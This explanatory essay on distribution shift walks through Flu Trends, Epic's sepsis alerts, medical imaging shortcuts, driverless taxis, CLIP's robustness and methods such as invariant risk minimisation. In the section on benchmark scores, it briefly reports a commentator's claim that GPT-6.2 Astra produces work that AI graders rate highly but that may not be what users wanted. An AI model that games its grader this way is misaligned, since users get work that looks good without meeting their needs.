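Swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, and Flu Trends underestimated it for months. Flu had always peaked in winter in the training data, so anything people search for in winter could help predict it. The engineers had already removed some of these searches by hand, including ones about high-school basketball. Through the remaining searches, the model probably still used the season as a shortcut feature, which stopped working when an epidemic came in summer.

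Google responded with a larger model of about 160 variables. The new model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, a period that includes the season Marcus cites as a warning, and sometimes by more than 50%. The most likely explanation is concept shift, because the same volume of searches now corresponded to fewer sick people. News reports can prompt healthy people to look up flu. Google had also begun to suggest extra search terms in 2011, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. The political scientist Lazer (2014) wrote in *Mistaken Analysis* that Google had "assumed a constant relationship" between flu searches and flu. The company closed the service in 2015 after two more updates.

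### Would last week's figure have been better?

Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and colleagues compared Flu Trends with the recency heuristic, Gigerenzer's rule of repeating the latest week's figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 9% of the true value and Flu Trends' was 20%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. This comparison slightly favors the rule because it uses the CDC's final figures, which were not complete until weeks later. With the CDC's initial figures, the errors were 13% for the rule and 20% for Flu Trends.

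The *International Journal of Forecasting* published four commentaries on the comparison. All four endorsed testing complex models against simple ones, but they disagreed about what the result meant. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that the rule won because it adapts quickly, and that its simplicity was beside the point. Suppose the weekly figure is an average μ plus random noise with variance σ², and the average then moves to μ*. A model that keeps predicting μ has an average squared error of

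(μ* − μ)² + σ²

until someone updates it. The recency heuristic misses the move once. After that, its error is the difference between two weeks' noise, so its average squared error is 2σ² if the noise is independent from week to week. The heuristic is therefore better when the average has moved by more than σ, one standard deviation of the noise, and worse when it has moved by less. In a perfectly stable world, its squared error is twice that of the fixed model.

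Castle also points out that the heuristic lags behind exponential growth. If flu doubled every week, the prediction would always be half the true figure. Moss, in *Commentary on “Transparent modeling of influenza incidence”*, considers one week's notice too short to plan an outbreak response. Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, object that one time series and a few rival methods can't support a general conclusion, and that the heuristic gives no range of uncertainty. The original study did include regional data too, and the heuristic had the smaller error in most weeks in all ten US surveillance regions.

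Katsikopoulos and colleagues report in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* that adding part of the latest week's change to the prediction improved it only slightly. They accept that bigger data and more complex models may give more accurate predictions in stable worlds.

The search data were still useful. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, trained a new model every week to correct Google's latest estimate, using the CDC's and Google's figures for recent weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimates were badly wrong. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first release, and adding them to a standard forecasting method improved its predictions in all but two regions. A fairly complex method also did well once it could adjust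 to recent data, which supports Castle's explanation.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn doctors that a patient was developing sepsis. It was a form of logistic regression, which combines recorded facts about a patient in a weighted sum, not a deep network. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually score such models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) measured an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to the 2025 review *Machine Learning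 and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the model caught 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. These figures imply that it raised an alert in nearly a fifth of all hospitalisations.

Label shift alone can't explain the lower AUROC, because AUROC compares a patient with sepsis with one without and so changes only if p(x|y) does. Part of the gap is concept shift, since Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

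The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order helps predict the eventual billing code but is little use as a warning.

Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Sepsis may be harder to detect in patients who are already very ill. In 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Chance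 explained almost none of the variation between sites, so this average is a poor guide for any single hospital. Epic's model of unplanned readmissions came much closer to the company's own figure, with a pooled AUROC of 0.70 against Epic's 0.73.

### A sepsis alert during COVID-19

In 2020, the University of Michigan paused the same model's sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at Michigan and 23 other hospitals. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

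Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average, but this can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day presumably came from COVID-19 patients and from others who were sicker than usual.

The mix of inputs had clearly changed, but the study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether p(y|x) had changed too. COVID-19 can cause organ failure, which would count as sepsis under the 2016 definition, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even those may have been of little help, because many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections.

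### Have newer versions closed the gap?

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients before switching it on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests. The original model, which kept running in the background, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits.

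In the table below, each health system's alert threshold is set so that the new model catches 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
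| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The large gap between Epic's AUROC figures and independent ones has mostly closed. It is hard to tell why, because Epic changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis when it introduced local tuning. The same score still doesn't mean the same thing at every hospital. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of cases, and perhaps far fewer. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC but only the third-highest share of correct alerts, mainly because sepsis is rarest there.

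The 60% figure excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are included, the same threshold catches about 42% of cases.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version after training it on patients from early 2023 at a group of Massachusetts hospitals. The study tested it on 198,494 visits from 2024 and scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition used in training, 0.94 under one that US hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health statistics. The number of visits with sepsis ranged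 from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. A hospital could therefore report quite different results for the same model and patients by using a different definition.

The choice of patients matters even more. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. They are easy to tell apart from the sickest patients, which raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75 under the training definition. Differences in the mix of patients may partly explain the results in the table above, since a typical visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth but nearly a day or longer at the other two.

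Dutta and colleagues detected no drift, but their test lasted less than six months. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

### Photographs of eyes and X-rays of lungs

The sepsis models work from patient records, but deep networks that read medical images have run into similar problems. In late 2018 Google began studying how its network for detecting diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) worked in Thai clinics. In earlier tests the network had been more than 90% accurate, about as good as a specialist. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google visited 11 clinics, watched nurses use the system and interviewed them, and published their findings in 2020.

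Many nurses had to photograph patients' eyes in rooms they could not properly darken. Pupils stay small in a bright room, so the photographs came out dim or blurred. The system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade, and the clinics were supposed to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere. This frustrated nurses who could see nothing wrong in some of the rejected pictures. Slow internet connections added to the delays.

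This was covariate shift, since the photographs had changed but the disease had not. The system rejected many of the unsuitable images instead of grading them, which is safer than giving a confident wrong answer. But its accuracy on the images it graded would not have revealed the problem. Later results were better. In 2022 Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a trial with more than 7,000 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, in which the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease and the specialists who checked the same images were 93.5% accurate.

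A 2018 experiment by John Zech and colleagues, though not a deployment, shows how a network can come to depend on where an X-ray was taken. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.93 on held-out X-rays from these two sources and 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University. Another network identified the hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Possible clues include the small metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

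The hospital was an excellent shortcut feature because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. Suppose that a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without, so, counting ties as half, the program's AUROC would be

½ × (1 + 0.92 − 0.20) = 0.86

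That is higher than the trained network's score at Indiana. Adding a second hospital to the training data can therefore raise the held-out score without making the network any better at recognising pneumonia.

### Driverless taxis

Nobody knows how typical these cases are. A widely used alert that misses most of the patients it should flag makes a more interesting paper than a minor one that works as expected, so published studies probably make deployed systems look worse than they are. But Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without validating them, so many failures may go unmeasured. The 2025 review of intensive care describes a more successful sepsis alert, TREWS, which researchers studied across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alert within three hours. The comparison was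 not randomised, so patients who got a quick response may have differed in other ways.

Driverless taxis are probably the most important counterexample. City streets change constantly, and anyone or anything can appear in front of a car. Yet by the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and was preparing to enter other cities, including London and Tokyo.

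In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to that January, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90%. The company analysed its own cars, although it publishes its data and US regulators require it to report crashes. Most of the miles were in Phoenix and San Francisco, so the averages are weaker evidence about newer cities.

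Part of this success comes from limiting the shift. Waymo maps an area in detail and drives there with human specialists before it carries passengers. It restricts the cars to that area and can suspend service in bad weather. These measures keep deployment conditions close to those the company has already tested. A hospital can't limit shift in the same way, because it can't turn away patients for having a new disease.

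Waymo also collects data from the whole fleet, so data from an unusual event in one city can contribute to the software used in all of them. When a car's software has low confidence, it can request advice from a remote worker. The safety record is therefore good evidence that a company can manage a changing world with enough data, updates and restrictions, but weaker evidence that a fixed model would do as well in an unfamiliar city without these supports.

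Rare events can still happen within a restricted area. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car from Cruise, a rival company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in 2024.

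Waymo's cars have also made mistakes that crash statistics hardly reflect. In 2025 they illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, in some cases after a software update meant to prevent it. The company issued a recall in December. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, so the same mistake could have gone unnoticed in cities where buses don't have them.

Later that month, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that replies came late. Cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service. The developers had planned for cars to encounter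 dark signals, but not for so many to do so at the same time.

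## Does training on far more data solve the problem?

Waymo's cars can handle changing streets partly because the company collects data from so many of them. Developers of general-purpose models go much further, training on so many pictures and documents that few inputs in deployment should be completely new. How well this works depends on where the extra data comes from. More examples from the old distribution p help a model learn p more precisely, but only examples from other sources change p itself and can bring it closer to the new distribution q.

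### Effective robustness

A larger training set usually raises accuracy on the ordinary benchmark, and models with better benchmark scores usually do better on shifted data too. To separate the two effects, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness, a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its benchmark score would predict. They fitted a line β to the scores of ordinary models on both test sets and defined

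effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on the benchmark)

For example, the ImageNetV2 line predicts that a model with 80% accuracy on the original images will score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new ones. A model that scores 72% instead has an effective robustness of 3.4 points. A model that lost no accuracy at all would have 11.4. (Taori and colleagues fitted their lines on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so their figures would be slightly different.)

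A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse. Suppose a model on the line, with scores of 80% on the benchmark and 68.6% on shifted data, starts answering a quarter of all images at random. Its scores fall to about 60% and 51.5%. The line predicts only 46.4% at a benchmark score of 60%, so the damaged model has an effective robustness of about 5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a technique produces. In this example it is −17 points.

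Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that used techniques meant to improve robustness. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, such as new photographs of the same objects. The main exception was training on more data, but the gains were small. A network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, and one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection gained 1.1. Another network trained on the same Google collection had slightly negative effective robustness. They expected diminishing returns from larger datasets and thought the problem would probably need new algorithms.

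### When a better score carries over

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models and found similar lines for satellite images from later years, wildlife photographs from new camera locations and several rebuilt benchmarks. On a suitable scale, a line explained 98% of the variation between models on the satellite images and over 99% on ImageNetV2. Older methods, such as nearest neighbours, followed the same lines as deep networks.

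The researchers also trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of its training images. Larger subsets raised accuracy on both the original and the new test images, but the models stayed on the same line, so more data of the same kind gave them no effective robustness.

The pattern did not hold for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test how well models detect breast cancer that has spread. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. Training on altered copies of the images reduced it significantly, but training the models on ImageNet first did not make their accuracy at the new hospital more predictable.

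The relationship can even reverse, so that models with higher benchmark accuracy do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. Roughly, a model can often fit a wrong label only by relying on something irrelevant in that example, such as a speck on a slide. This may do little harm on similar data but a lot once the irrelevant features change.

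### What CLIP changed

OpenAI's CLIP, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), was the first model to show large effective robustness on many natural shifts. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. CLIP turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for the rest. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its list with the list for a phrase describing each class, such as "a photo of a whippet", and chooses the closest. This lets it classify ImageNet's photographs without training on ImageNet's labels, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

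Used this way, CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts by up to 75%. OpenAI's researchers then fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled training images, which removed almost all of the effective robustness. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain comparable to about three years of progress, but average accuracy on the shifted data fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely copies ImageNet's collection process, but fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 4.7 on artistic depictions.

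The researchers could not say why. One possibility is that the classifier learned ImageNet's labelling habits, as other leading models apparently had.

CLIP also did badly on MNIST. It classified 88% of the handwritten digits correctly, and logistic regression on the raw pixels did better. CLIP's error rate was about 15 times that of the small convolutional network Yadav and Bottou trained on MNIST. When OpenAI's researchers searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no images that resembled MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP did little to fix deep learning's brittleness, and called the hope that varied training data would cover every kind of input "a naive assumption".

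### Tracing the gain to the data

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing, and the training objective of matching images with captions.

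Earlier experiments, such as those with subsets of CIFAR-10, had shown that changing the number of images from the same source does not affect effective robustness. To test the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained one model on these images with the text and another with ordinary class labels. Both followed roughly the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

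They then tried nearly the reverse, using varied images but hardly any language. A CLIP model trained on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs scored 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on shifted data. The researchers also trained a network on the photographs alone, then taught it the classes by searching the captions for class names, which labeled only 11% of the photographs. This network scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar to the CLIP model's.

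The phrases used in testing made little difference to robustness. In over a hundred variations, changing them raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, much like the random answers in the example above. Models trained on ImageNet with other pair-matching objectives also showed little or no effective robustness, which left the source of the images as the remaining explanation.

These experiments are good evidence that the source of the data matters, but they do not show which images were responsible for the gain. Fang and colleagues attribute it to diversity but did not measure diversity separately. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found the same pattern with more training sets, although its CLIP models kept significant robustness after further training on ImageNet. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust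 than standard models to shifts other than natural ones.

### Had CLIP already seen similar pictures?

Pencil sketches are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but they may be familiar to one trained on images from the web. LAION-400M, a public web collection used to train open versions of CLIP, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04% of them.

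Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by retraining CLIP after removing images similar to the test sketches. They combined ImageNet with about 200 million LAION images. For each test sketch, they removed every LAION image more similar to it than the most similar image in ImageNet's training set. This took out 8.3 million images and left a training set no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

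Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same benchmark score would get about 14%, so the new model still had about 31 points of effective robustness. The team concluded that close matches between training and test images could not explain most of CLIP's success.

However, removing the images closest to a test sketch of a dog leaves plenty of other sketches in the training data. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, ambiguous or renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics), and used most of these to train classifiers to sort the unlabelled images. At least 6.4% of the images in a training set from the earlier study, or around 11 million, were renditions.

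They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with CLIP models trained on mixed collections of the same size. The tests also excluded images of the wrong style.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
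| Natural images with 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on them. The drop in accuracy was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more natural images did not make up for the missing renditions. The classifier that selected the natural images was about 98% precise, so up to roughly a million of the 57 million may not have been natural images, and the 17.8% figure may be slightly too high.

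This experiment is a better test of generalisation to a new style than the earlier one, and it shows that much of CLIP's success with drawings came from training on drawings. Still, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The model trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as ordinary CLIP on new photographs, including ObjectNet's.

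That last result could have the same explanation, since the web also contains many pictures of household objects in odd positions. In the 2023 study, removing the images most similar to ObjectNet's hardly changed accuracy on ObjectNet, but this did not remove every image in that style. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that current tests may overestimate how well models such as CLIP handle truly unfamiliar data.

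### A benchmark of unusual concepts

*What Remains OOD?* introduced OODConceptBench in October 2026 to test whether vision-language models recognise concepts outside the usual benchmark classes. The benchmark covers 560 concepts in seven groups, including things that change over time, cultural items, fine textures and fictional objects. Its images come from web searches and image generators. The paper reports results for the full set of 30,752 images and a hard subset of 14,285.

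Each model compares an image with the phrase for its concept and must give a similarity above a threshold. The threshold is set separately for each model, at a level that about 95% of ordinary images, such as pets and handwritten digits, do not exceed for any of the phrases. These are the average recognition rates by year of release:

| Models released in | Number of models | Full set | Hard set |
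|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

The hard-set rate more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, but much of the increase comes from how the researchers chose the images. They kept images that a small version of CLIP from 2021 matched poorly with their concepts. Three of the five models from 2021 are versions of CLIP, and they averaged only 13.6%. The other two averaged 36.6%, which is a fairer starting point for measuring the increase.

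The dip in 2023 is also misleading, because that year's average includes two models trained at small scale, which scored 0.5% and 10.6%. Without them, the average would be about 46%. A better test of scale compares two models from the DataComp project that have the same type of network but different amounts of training. The one with more training recognised 58.3% of the hard images, and the other recognised 42.4%.

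Progress also varied between the groups of concepts. From 2021 to 2025, recognition of concepts that change over time rose from 12.7% to 43.8% on the hard set, though some of this gain may come from newer training data rather than more of it. Recognition of cultural concepts fell from 77.8% to 66.2% on the full set. All four 2025 models are versions of SigLIP2, so this may not hold for other models from that year.

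The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. About 38% of the hard images are computer-generated, and the benchmark has no human score for comparison. Its makers checked the images for technical faults but kept the concept assigned to each image when it was collected. An image that does not show its assigned concept is likely to match it poorly, so wrong labels are probably more common in the hard set, as Guo found with ImageNet-Hard.

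The scoring method can pass a model even if another phrase matches the image better, or fail it even if the correct phrase is the best match. It scores all 37 models on image-text similarity, so the results are weak evidence about newer systems that can describe a picture, reason about it or look something up.

### Definitions and documents in the prompt

When Marcus wrote about deep learning in 2018, his typical example was a classifier with a fixed list of categories. If the meaning of a category changed, developers generally had to collect new labels and retrain the classifier. A user of a current language model can instead put the new definition in the prompt.

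Let d be the definition that people are using. A conventional classifier learns p(y|x) under one definition, so a new definition causes concept shift. A language model that receives d as part of its input can estimate p(y|x, d), which need not change when d does, so a new definition is only a change in the input. For example, a classifier trained on hypertension labels from before 2017 would still label a reading of 134/84 as not hypertensive, but a language model can apply the new threshold if the prompt includes the 2017 guideline. Similarly, it can get Messi's current team from a recent news article.

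CLIP was an early example of a model whose users can change its categories by changing their names. One of OpenAI's tests used video frames with the label "person", which is not an ImageNet class. To predict that label with ImageNet models, researchers had to combine the classes for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, whereas CLIP could use the word "person" directly. Using each dataset's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly because of large gains on a few datasets.

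A badly chosen list of labels can also cause errors. OpenAI's researchers had CLIP sort photographs of faces using labels for race and gender, along with animal names and crime-related terms such as "thief". It put 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 under an animal or crime label. Adding the label "child" reduced this to 4.3% without any change to the model.

Recent models can work from much longer material. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from November 2026, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. As far as the author could tell, no public instructions existed. The model inspected the keyboard's control software, worked out how the lights and knob work, and built six games. This is one user's trial, but a model that relied only on facts from its training would probably have failed.

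Written guidance does not always help enough. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, from the research group Epoch AI, introduced a test in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. Epoch AI found little evidence that the models learned from experience. In its fuller results, it reports that they struggled even with an explicit strategy guide and tried few of the possible types of card deck.

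A new definition also helps only if someone knows the old one is out of date and can state the new one. A blood-pressure threshold is easy to write down, but the boundary between a cup and a bowl is not. People also often leave out part of what they want. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

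### How far can scale go?

A good argument for scale is that developers can remove much of a distribution shift by widening the training data, even if models get no better at generalising. Users have little reason to care whether a model recognises a sketch because it learned something general about shapes or because it trained on millions of sketches. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiment, replacing some training photographs with drawings more than doubled accuracy on drawings and lowered accuracy on photographs by only about one percentage point.

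The latest models also do well in settings that are new to them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. It also quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as finding that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated test of controlling a two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic reports that the model's skill with robots extends to tasks it was never explicitly trained to do.

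These results make it hard to argue that large models only repeat their training data. But they do not isolate the effect of data, because OpenAI also credits years of work on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards.

Critics of scale can reply that wide training data makes the remaining gaps harder to find. Researchers knew that ImageNet contained almost no sketches, so they could use sketches to test a model on an unfamiliar style. To run such a test on a model trained on much of the web, they may first have to sort millions of images, and companies often don't publish their training data. The gaps are also unlikely to be random. For instance, web collections contain few pictures of poor households, and large models still do worse on such pictures. And if people redefine a category after training, the training data won't contain the new definition,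 however much of it there is.

Models have also done much worse on open-ended work than on hard problems with clear answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a 2026 experiment that gave leading AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed what the agents wrote and clearly rejected both attempts.

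Good benchmark scores can also hide problems that users notice. In most of the results OpenAI released with GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's and Anthropic's top scores are similar, but Zvi reports that most feedback on Astra has been negative. Zvi thinks Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

Poor judgement could explain these failures just as well as distribution shift could. Unlike a mathematics problem, which has a definite answer and stays the same, a research task may have no agreed answer even if nothing in the world changes.

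## Can models be trained or updated to cope with change?

No dataset can cover changes that come after training. Developers can try to train a model that relies only on patterns likely to last, or they can keep updating it after deployment. So far, the evidence for updating is stronger.

### Learning what stays the same

Shuffling gave MNIST matching training and test sets, but Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that it also destroys information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next. They propose keeping the data from each source, which they call an environment, separate. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country are on grass, and 90% in another. A classifier should not rely on the link between cows and grass, because it varies, but it can rely on the shape of a cow, which is much the same in both countries.

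Let Rᵉ(f) be the average loss of model f in environment e. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all the training examples together. Invariant risk minimisation divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a label. The objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best classifier for the features Φ in every training environment separately

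The condition rules out features such as grass, because the best way to use them differs between environments. The method assumes that some set of features predicts the label equally well everywhere. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) states this formally as a requirement that the expected label for given features be the same in all environments, including those that supplied no training data. Solving the problem exactly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that grows when a small change to w would lower the loss in any one environment.

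They tested this on coloured MNIST digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time in every environment. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
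|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant training worked here, but the test was extreme. A classifier that uses only colour is right as often as colour matches the label, so ordinary training would probably have been more accurate in any new environment where colour matched more than about 70% of the time. Giving up a shortcut feature helps only if the shortcut becomes much less reliable.

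Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that invariance in the training environments carries over to new ones covers only linear models, and it requires enough environments that differ sufficiently from one another. No choice of features can prepare a model for a new definition of a category, such as the 2017 definition of hypertension.

### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training starts from groups that the developer has defined, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. It chooses the model f that solves

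minimise, over f, the largest value of R^g(f) among the groups g

If groups become more or less common while the examples within each group stay the same, the new error rate is a weighted average of the group error rates, so it can't exceed the worst of them. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of cows on grass and 40% of cows on sand. If the share of cows on sand rises from 5% to 50%, the model's error rate on cows rises from 3.9% to 21%. A model that is wrong on 8% of each group would do worse on the original test, but its error rate would stay at 8%.

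Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that worst-group training alone does little for large networks. These can fit every training example, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group. Importance weighting loses its effect in deep networks for much the same reason. Stopping training early, or penalising large connection strengths more than usual, solved much of the problem. Combined with worst-group training, these measures raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

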